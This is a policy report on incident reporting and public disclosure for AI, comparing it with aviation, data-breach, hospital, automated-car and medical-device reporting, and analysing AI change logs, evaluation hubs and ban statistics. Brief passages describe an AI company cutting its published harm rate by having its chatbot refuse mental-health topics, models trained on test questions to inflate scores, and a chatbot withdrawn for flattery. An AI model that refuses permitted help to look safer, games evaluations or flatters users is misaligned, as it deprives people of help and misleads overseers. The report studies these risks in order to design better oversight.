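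People's reporting habits are another reason to connect the sources, because an agency that waited for complaints to reach it would miss most of them. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

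*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that companies should share more with both regulators and the public because no single organisation sees everything. As a precedent, it cites Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers and publishes it for economic monitoring and research. The paper also recommends that companies put a senior member of staff in charge of monitoring after release.

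They are more cautious about monitoring conversations, warning that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. One option they mention is to monitor usage only by businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Some sensitive information might go only to specific regulators. They argue mainly for giving governments and vetted researchers better access, with publication where it serves the public interest.

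Neither paper tests its proposal. Connected data would help a regulator spot patterns, but the regulator would still need a comparison group to show that a product caused harm. Results in other industries have also been uneven. According to both papers, accident investigation by transport safety boards has sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

### Confidential reports in aviation

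After the TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting close calls and other hazards. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA brought in NASA because its own enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the system, according to the pilots' association AOPA in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

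Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily send NASA reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may call the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the part of the form that names the reporter, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. According to NASA, the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

People who file reports also get limited protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. They must also have had no violation in the previous five years and must file the report within ten days.

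NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to organisations that can. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts. These numbers measure activity, but without a comparison with similar flying under a different system, they cannot establish how many accidents the reporting system prevented.

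NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents keeps only identities secret, though aviation is sometimes used as an argument for keeping incident reports secret. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and a database that anyone can search. Experts select the reports that enter the database, which the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association put at about 7% of all reports in 2018.

A copy of the system, made for American railways and also run by NASA, did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. An independent recipient and a promise of confidentiality are evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in taking part. The FAA had also involved the aviation industry early in the design of its system.

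Near-miss reporting is the part of this model most worth copying for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, so they offer much more to learn from. An independent body could take reports from AI companies' employees, offer them conditional protection and publish the patterns it finds. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a report about an unusual failure could identify both the company and the team. AI companies also compete fiercely and have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

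Compulsory reports would therefore need to supplement voluntary ones. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would require reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and other serious events, but keep reports of near misses voluntary.

### Data-breach notices

Breach notification laws fall between confidential reporting and publication. They require an organisation that loses control of personal data to tell the people affected, who can then close accounts or freeze their credit. The laws are also meant to pressure firms into improving their security. By the end of 2009, 45 American states had adopted one. They did so at different times, which allowed researchers to compare states.

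Romanosky and colleagues studied the effect of state data breach disclosure laws using identity-theft reports made to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. After controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Corporate breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the reduction in all identity theft would be only about 2%.

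Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of different provisions separately. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" state, a mix of states without the provision, weighted to match the adopting state's earlier record. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
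|---|---|
| A state's first breach notification law | −5.6% |
| Firms must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Firms must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed time limit for telling consumers | −9.3% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Firms must give notice even when they judge the risk to be low | +4.9% |

These are average changes, and some states moved in the opposite direction, so small differences between the rows may mean little. Because the data count reports of identity theft rather than actual thefts, the increase in the last row might mean that extra notices prompted more victims to come forward, although Kesari found little evidence for this. It could also mean that people ignored important notices because they had received too many trivial ones. Either way, the result is a reason to set a threshold for sending everyone a warning.

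The results also favour telling both a regulator and the people affected. Kesari attributes this to agencies having more expertise and resources than the average consumer. Businesses that deploy an AI model might play a similar role. For example, a hospital told about a fault can check hundreds of cases, while a patient can check only their own.

The idea that customers punish careless firms has weaker support. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied the American home improvement chain Home Depot after criminals stole 56 million of its customers' card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of the main competitor within three miles with 114 that did not, over 20 weeks. If customers were angry enough to leave, sales should have fallen more at the stores near the competitor, but the researchers found no such difference.

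But the test was not very sensitive. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, with a margin of error wide enough to include a relative fall of about 16%. The estimate for store visits was more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The data covered debit card purchases through one bank, and the method could not detect a loss that affected all the stores equally. An earlier study that Hydari and colleagues cite found that customers of another retailer spent less after a breach, although the effect faded. Developers should probably not expect bad publicity alone to make AI companies careful.

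### Hospital report cards

In 1989 New York became the first American state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, and Pennsylvania later published similar report cards. Patients could now compare surgeons' death rates, but surgeons could lower their rates by turning away high-risk patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and 10 with a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8%. The surgeon could cut it to 2% by refusing the ten high-risk patients, without operating any better. Adjusting the published figures for patients' risk reduces this incentive, but only if the adjustment accounts for the risks surgeons can see.

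*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied the effects of the report cards using the 1987 to 1994 records of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that did not appear on the report cards. The one benefit was that hospitals and patients became better matched, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that overall the report cards led to greater use of resources and worse outcomes, especially for sicker patients, at least in the short run. The evidence for a rise in average mortality was statistically marginal, according to *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of such studies.

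More recent evidence is more encouraging. Leivaditis and colleagues reviewed the research on heart surgery and found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also continued signs that surgeons avoid high-risk patients. They list less willingness to try innovative techniques as another possible side effect.

It is also unclear how much patients use the information. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, includes a New York study in which a higher risk-adjusted death rate reduced by 7% to 8% a surgeon's odds of being chosen. A Pennsylvania study found no effect on referrals. According to *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, patients generally do not base their decisions on such data.

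AI companies could respond to published figures much as the surgeons did. If a company had to publish its rate of harmful answers about mental health, it could lower the rate by refusing to discuss the subject. That would protect some users, but others would lose useful help or turn to a worse product that publishes nothing. Publishing the rate of refusals alongside the rate of harmful answers would reveal this tactic, as would figures covering all of a company's products. The figures could also be adjusted for risk, as with surgeons, because a chatbot for people in crisis will have more dangerous conversations than a shopping chatbot.

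### Who should see what

The evidence favours tiered access, in which the amount of detail depends on the audience. Affected people need a warning they can act on, while investigators need the logs.

| Information | Who should get the full version | What everyone should be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed fault that users or deployers can act on | The people and businesses affected, promptly | A dated notice with advice |
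| Failure and refusal rates | Regulators and researchers | The rates, with definitions, sample sizes and changes in method |
| Use by sector, region and purpose | Regulators or a statistics office | Broad totals, after a delay if necessary |
| A serious incident | The regulator, at once | A summary of the cause and the remedy, once it is safe to publish |
| A near miss | An independent body that protects reporters | Recurring patterns, without names |
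| A working method of attack | The developer, other exposed companies and security agencies | The type of weakness, with details after a fix |
| Private conversations | A few authorised staff; vetted researchers, with users' consent or strong privacy protection | Totals that do not identify anyone |
| The regulator's handling of reports | Auditors or legislators | Numbers received, time taken and action ordered |

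Each delay in publishing needs an end date or a regular review by someone outside the company. Otherwise a company could postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely by saying it was still working on a fix. If nobody knows how to fix a weakness, the reviewer would have to weigh how much the details would help attackers against how much other companies and their customers need them to protect themselves.

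## What has public reporting on automated cars and medical AI shown?

US companies have had to report crashes of automated cars to a federal regulator since 2021. Makers of medical devices, including those that use AI, have had a similar duty since the 1980s. In both fields, the regulator publishes most of what it receives. Outside researchers have used the crash reports to compare one company's driverless taxis with human drivers, but only because that company also voluntarily discloses its mileage. The medical reports reveal much less about AI, partly because a device that slowly becomes less accurate may never cause a distinct incident to report.

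### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects crash reports under a Standing General Order. The order binds only the companies it names, 106 of them in 2026, including carmakers, software developers and operators of driverless fleets. It treats "Level 2" driver-assistance systems differently from automated driving systems, which cover Levels 3 to 5. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person must stay attentive throughout. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they need no human driver within their service areas.

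Companies must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, even if the software handed control back to a person just before the impact. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the deadline is counted from the day a company receives notice of the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

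The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, and relaxed several of the rules.

| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days; the car must have hit someone, or another vehicle in the crash must have |
| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
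| Tow-away, automated driving | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away, driver assistance | Five days | No report unless something else triggers one |
| Lesser crash, automated driving | Monthly, whatever the damage | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| A month with nothing to report | A report confirming this | No report |
| A crash known to several companies | A report from each | Usually one report |

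NHTSA's 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain the longer deadline. The one-day rule had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. Yet NHTSA often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted it directly about especially noteworthy crashes anyway. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year under the new rules and estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours on them, down from 31,319.

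The loss of tow-away reports for driver-assistance systems is harder to defend. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* singled it out and argued that the regulator should strengthen the programme. A car too damaged to drive away has probably been in a fairly serious crash, even if no air bags deployed and nobody went to hospital.

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the collection for three years. Most of the 14 responses supported the extension but proposed changes. NHTSA kept the order as it was, and it lasts until April 2028. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, NHTSA has also announced plans to make the reporting duty permanent.

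NHTSA publishes the reports each month as files that anyone can download. Companies can ask it to withhold only three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA also removes personal details, the day of the month, and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

The published numbers depend heavily on how much each company learns about its cars' crashes. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash, or may not learn that the system was on. A company can therefore appear safer than others because it has less information about its cars.

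### Why crash counts need miles

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows how much work it takes to calculate a crash rate from the reports.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After they merged updates and duplicates, 977 incidents remained. They excluded 239 because the crash was not on a public road, the automation was not engaged, or the event was not really a crash, such as a parking gate's arm striking a car. They excluded two more because the narratives were unusable, which left 736.

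They then read every narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes at the time, but Americans leave more than half of all crashes unreported, so a direct comparison would have made the robotaxis look much worse than they were. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met this standard, even counting doubtful cases.

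Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude motorways.

Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.

Human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.06 crashes per million miles.

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 comparable crashes, fewer than Waymo's 64, but it did not publish the mileage outsiders would need to calculate a reliable rate. If its cars had covered 10 million miles without a driver, they would have crashed 4.1 times per million miles, about as often as people. At 32 million miles, Cruise's rate would have matched Waymo's, and at 50 million it would have been lower, at 0.82.

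The result for Waymo is fairly strong, but it has limits and is not evidence about other companies' cars. Judging what a person would have reported is subjective, and the human mileage came from larger areas than Waymo operated in. The difference was 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 3% higher. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

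Crash counts can also mislead when they describe one company over time. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while its crashes per million miles fell from 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Crashes rose as the fleet grew. The fall in the rate may be less impressive than it looks, because the 2023 figure may represent only about eight crashes. This would be the case if it refers to Los Angeles, where Waymo drove about 140,000 miles without a driver that year. Crash counts also don't establish fault. In 82 of the 186 crashes recorded in the county by October 5, 2026, the robotaxi was standing still.

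The method that Teoh and colleagues used will become impractical as fleets grow and the number of narratives increases. Companies had redacted nearly all the narratives at least in part, and some completely. The researchers want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, ban the redaction of whole narratives, introduce standard damage codes, and require monthly mileage reports by location that separate supervised from driverless miles. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

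### What happened when Cruise left something out

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars that November, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with NHTSA.

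Because of the reporting order, NHTSA could punish the misleading account as a violation. But no one could have found the omission without comparing the reports with other evidence, especially the car's own video. A reporting duty for AI companies would probably also need to give the regulator a right to see the logs behind a report.

### California's two kinds of report

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report collisions. The threshold was lower than NHTSA's current one, because any property damage counted. For years the state also collected disengagement reports, which recorded each time a test car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver took over.

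Journalists and investors often used disengagements to rank companies, treating more miles between them as a sign of better technology. Unlike the federal crash reports, these figures included mileage, but they were still a poor measure of safety. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 10,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over 50 times. The other tells them to wait until a collision seems likely, and they take over five times. The second company looks ten times better, though its testing is more dangerous. A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty suburban roads.

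According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, disengagement reports did not cover cars operating under deployment permits. This source of information therefore ended as a company moved from testing to public service.

The California DMV replaced its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls this the most significant update since driverless testing and deployment began in 2018. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction has left the system unable to do its part of the driving reliably. The new rules also require companies to report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, and they widen collision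 reporting, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

The new measures are closer to what people care about, and the mileage requirement fills the largest gap in the federal data, at least for California. However, the measure of system failures depends more on companies' judgement than the old measure did. Anyone can tell whether a car left autonomous mode, but engineers may disagree about whether a malfunction was the reason.

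### The FDA's database of device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports about medical devices in its MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, even if no one was hurt. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

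A report does not prove that the device caused the harm, and the FDA warns against using the database to calculate how often devices fail. Many events go unreported, and the reports do not include the number of times people used the device, just as the automated car reports lack mileage.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports in the database for the 823 AI devices it examined, which the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products, notably a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The database cannot show whether the hundreds of devices with no reports work well, are used by few hospitals, or have failed without anyone recognising it.

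Reports about medical AI devices often leave out the information needed to judge what the AI did. Such a report can be about a broken cable as well as a wrong diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. They judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI, while 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell.

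In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues closely read the narratives in 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 and traced 82% of the events to problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images. Only 7% of the events arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as the rest. Such findings are useful to hospitals and manufacturers, although they do not show how common these problems are among all the devices in use.

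### Why a slow decline rarely becomes an event

Suppose an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans catches 92% of bleeds when the FDA clears it. Two years later, after hospitals have bought new scanners, it catches 85%, so the share it misses has nearly doubled. But the manufacturer always told buyers that the tool would miss some bleeds, so each miss looks like an expected error to the doctor who finds it, and there may be no single case that anyone would think to report.

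A hospital would have to compare the tool's answers with the eventual diagnoses of many patients to detect the decline. It would need about 320 confirmed bleeds from before the change and 320 from after it to have an 80% chance of catching a fall of this size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A hospital that sees 60 bleeds a year would need more than five years to collect each group. Several hospitals could collect enough cases much sooner by pooling their results, but a database of individual events does not pool results for them.

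### The reports that stayed hidden until 2019

For about two decades, the FDA also let some manufacturers report well-known problems in summaries that never appeared in MAUDE, its public database. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019), a Kaiser Health News investigation, reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this separate system since 2016. In 2016 alone, it received nearly 10,000 reports of surgical stapler problems, compared with fewer than 100 in MAUDE. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million old reports.

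These reports were mostly about ordinary devices, not AI. Summarising them made sense because a regulator learns little from reading thousands of reports of the same known fault. But it was a mistake to leave the totals out of the database that surgeons and researchers were searching. A surgeon who looked up staplers would have found a short list and could reasonably have concluded that problems were rare. Any scheme for AI that lets companies summarise routine failures should publish the totals beside the individual reports.

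### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This is awkward for AI, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", under which a manufacturer can make certain later changes without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

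The maker of the bleed detector might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the new version catches at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The maker could not use the plan to start selling the tool for detecting tumours. If the new version failed the test, the old one would stay in use.

This is a good way to handle deliberate updates, but it does not by itself show when an unchanged tool has become less accurate because its surroundings have changed. The FDA has started to address that problem separately. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance encouraging manufacturers to plan how to monitor performance after release, and in September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. Neither step required manufacturers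 to publish accuracy figures from use.

### What carries over to chatbots and agents

Several features of the crash order would work for general AI systems with little change. The reporting deadline could start when a company hears of a possible failure instead of when it finishes investigating, and the company would have to correct its first report later if needed. Publication could be the default, with a short list of fields that companies may ask to withhold. The software version should not be on that list, because without it nobody can tell whether an update caused a fault. Regulators would also need to record changes to the reporting rules alongside the data. For example, the number of minor robotaxi crashes in the federal files could fall after June 2025 only because NHTSA stopped collecting some of them.

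Exposure is much harder to define for chatbots and agents than for cars. A mile is an imperfect measure of driving, since a mile in a crowded city is riskier than one on an empty road, but it is the same distance for every company. Chatbots and agents have no equivalent unit. Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks in January, averaging ten actions each, and takes 50 harmful actions. In June it carries out the same number of tasks, but they average 40 actions each, and it takes 100 harmful actions. Its rate of harmful actions has doubled per task but halved per action.

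| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks | 5 | 10 |
| Harmful actions per 10,000 actions | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agent has become twice as dangerous by one measure and half as dangerous by the other. Both measures are correct, and a company free to choose would be tempted to publish the second. Requiring companies to publish both totals and the number of harmful actions would let readers calculate either rate.

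General-purpose chatbots are also harder to evaluate because they have no fixed use. A tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans has one job, and a later diagnosis can show whether it was right. People ask a chatbot for recipes, legal advice and comfort, and there may be no agreed right answer or comparable human record to judge it against. A change plan modelled on the FDA's could protect users of a refund chatbot, because its maker can test the main return rules before each update. But the developer of a general-purpose model could not list every use that an update might affect.

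Developers also differ in what they can observe. Waymo runs its own cars and learns of a collision from their sensors. A chatbot developer is more like the manufacturer of a Level 2 car, because other people use its product. The chatbot developer may have a complete transcript of bad medical advice but never learn that the patient followed it. Requiring reports only from developers would miss many such cases, however strict the deadline.

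Reporting will therefore work best when a general system is used for a narrow task. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge notes can count the notes, check a sample against the patients' records and report the errors for each version of the model. The model's developer could not produce a comparable figure for everything else people use it for.

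## Which forms of continuing disclosure are practical?

Several kinds of disclosure are practical, although no developer can publish a single failure rate for everything people do with a general-purpose model. AI companies already publish change logs, test results, counts of banned accounts, and reports of attacks and faults. Anthropic also publishes regular assessments of the risks its models pose. Most of these publications are voluntary, so each company decides what to include and when to stop.

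### Change logs and amended system cards

A change log is a dated list of what a company has altered. For the refund chatbot, a useful entry would give the time of Tuesday's update, the wording of the new instruction and the results of any tests on questions about returns. An entry such as "improved response length" would be true but useless to the shop.

Logs take little extra work because engineers already record changes to run the software. Developers can also publish them within hours, which matters because some changes are short-lived. Anthropic added the line that hurt Claude Code's work and removed it four days later, so a monthly summary might not have included it.

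Nearly every large developer keeps some kind of change log. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and all 13 earned the point for a change log. But six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without one, a business that builds on a model may not know which version a log entry refers to.

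Some companies also publish their system prompts. Anthropic includes them in its developer documentation. xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Readers can compare two versions of a prompt word by word, without relying on the company's summary of the changes. But changes to weights, filters and routers do not appear in a prompt, and outsiders may be unable to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

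A company can also amend a system card when it learns something after release. In October 2025 OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations, such as those with people in distress, which compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model. An addendum like this takes more work than a log entry because someone has to rerun the tests. The company should leave the original card in place and date each addition, because if it rewrites the card without saying so, readers can no longer use the card as evidence of what the company knew at release.

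### Evaluation results refreshed after release

OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025. Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025) lists four groups of tests, which cover harmful content, hallucinations, "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI said that system cards describe safety at launch, while the hub would let it keep sharing results afterwards.

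OpenAI promised to publish "a subset" of its results and update them "periodically", according to the announcement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. It could therefore leave out an embarrassing test or let a year pass between updates without breaking its promise. None of the four groups measured flattery, although OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for that fault about two weeks earlier.

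A large developer can afford to publish refreshed results. Detecting a three-point fall in a coding tool's success rate takes 3,700 tasks. Running them weekly, at 50 cents of computing per task, would cost about $96,000 a year, although writing new tasks would probably cost more than running them.

A small drop in a high score can mean a large increase in failures. Suppose a model refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests in March and 99% in June. The two bars look almost the same on a chart, but the share of dangerous requests the model answers has doubled, from 0.5% to 1%. Publishing the failure rate instead of the success rate would make the decline obvious, as long as the test includes enough questions to measure it.

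A company can also improve its published score by training the model on questions like those in the test, and this becomes easier the longer the test stays the same. Replacing all the questions would make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. One compromise is to replace a quarter of them each time, keep the new ones private until after the run, and publish separate scores for old and new questions. If the model does much better on the old ones, readers have reason to suspect that it was trained for the test. Each result should also include a date and the name of the snapshot, the fixed version of the model that the company tested.

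### Statistics on use and misuse

Usage statistics describe what people do with a system. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people give Claude. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area, but they also found that no company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Without those figures, a report that 3% of a chatbot's conversations are about health could mean 30,000 conversations or 30 million.

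OpenAI's October 2025 figures on user distress were easier to interpret because they were shares of a known total. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A company that wanted to sound reassuring could quote only the share of messages, which is smaller partly because even a person in crisis sends many messages about other things.

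Statistics on misuse usually count a company's responses to it. Anthropic launched its transparency hub, a set of public pages about its safety practices, with figures on banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, government requests for data, and reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house NCMEC. It has published the figures on bans every six months since, most recently in July 2026. The regular schedule is useful because readers can easily notice a missing edition.

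### What 11.4 million bans can tell a reader

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). Those for the second half of 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, which repeats the company's numbers.

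| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the latest period. The increase may reflect a surge in misuse, better detection by Anthropic, many more Claude users, or a few people creating millions of fake accounts.

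The numerator counts banned accounts, and one person can open hundreds. It also mixes very different offences. In August 2025 Anthropic said the bans were for violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. Someone who logged in from an unsupported country may therefore count the same as someone who used Claude to write malware. The wider description already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it cannot by itself explain the jump that followed.

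Anthropic does not report how many accounts were active at some point in those six months, so readers cannot calculate the share it banned. That share would be 11.4% if the total were 100 million and 2.9% if it were 400 million. The total would have to include accounts that Anthropic banned soon after they were opened, because a count of active accounts on the last day of June would leave out most of the banned accounts.

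The figures on appeals give a rough idea of how often the bans were mistaken. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.37% of the total. That would be the full number of mistakes if everyone whom it wrongly banned had appealed and its reviewers had always decided correctly. At the other extreme, people with wrongful bans might have been no more likely to appeal than anyone else. The success rate for appeals would then apply to all the bans:

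42,000 ÷ 398,000 × 11.4 million ≈ 1.2 million wrongful bans.

The true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers do, but that range is too wide to be much use. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous period, so the figures in each row of the table do not match exactly.

Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff who took no part in the original decisions review a random sample of 1,000 bans. If they found 30 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%. That would mean roughly 230,000 to 460,000 wrongful bans.

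The six-month total also doesn't show when the bans happened. Anthropic might have banned eight million accounts in one week after it changed a filter, or it might have banned a steady 1.9 million a month. Monthly totals, with the dates of major filter changes, would distinguish these cases.

Comparing companies is harder still. Suppose two companies each face two million attempts by spammers to open accounts. One lets the accounts open and bans them within a minute, while the other blocks the attempts at sign-up. The first reports two million bans and the second reports none, though they handled the problem equally well. A fair comparison would need both companies to count blocked sign-ups separately, break down bans by reason, cover the same months, define an active account the same way, and publish error rates from random samples.

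Two existing practices are partial models for continuing disclosure. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram have used random samples to estimate "prevalence", the share of all views in which someone saw content that broke the rules. This measures what users encountered rather than how much work moderators did. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires companies to report using standard templates. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) uses them but covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so it does not provide a comparable figure for the whole product.

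Anthropic's figures on child safety are also more informative than its figures on bans. Of 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, it attributes 12,614 to matches with known images, 2,018 to a classifier for new material, and 193 to other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming. Readers can see how many reports rest on the classifier, which is less certain than matching. They can also see that the three categories add up to 14,825, leaving 254 reports that Anthropic does not explain.

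### Reports on malicious users

Threat reports describe how people misused a system, how the company found them and what it did next. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several, and Google and Microsoft have written similar accounts of attackers' use of AI. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. With such a report, other developers can look for the same pattern in their own logs, and potential victims can learn what such an attack looks like.

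Reports on misuse investigations can appear every few months. They are expensive because investigators must link related accounts, establish what happened outside the chatbot and perhaps wait for the police. Publishing too early could warn others involved.

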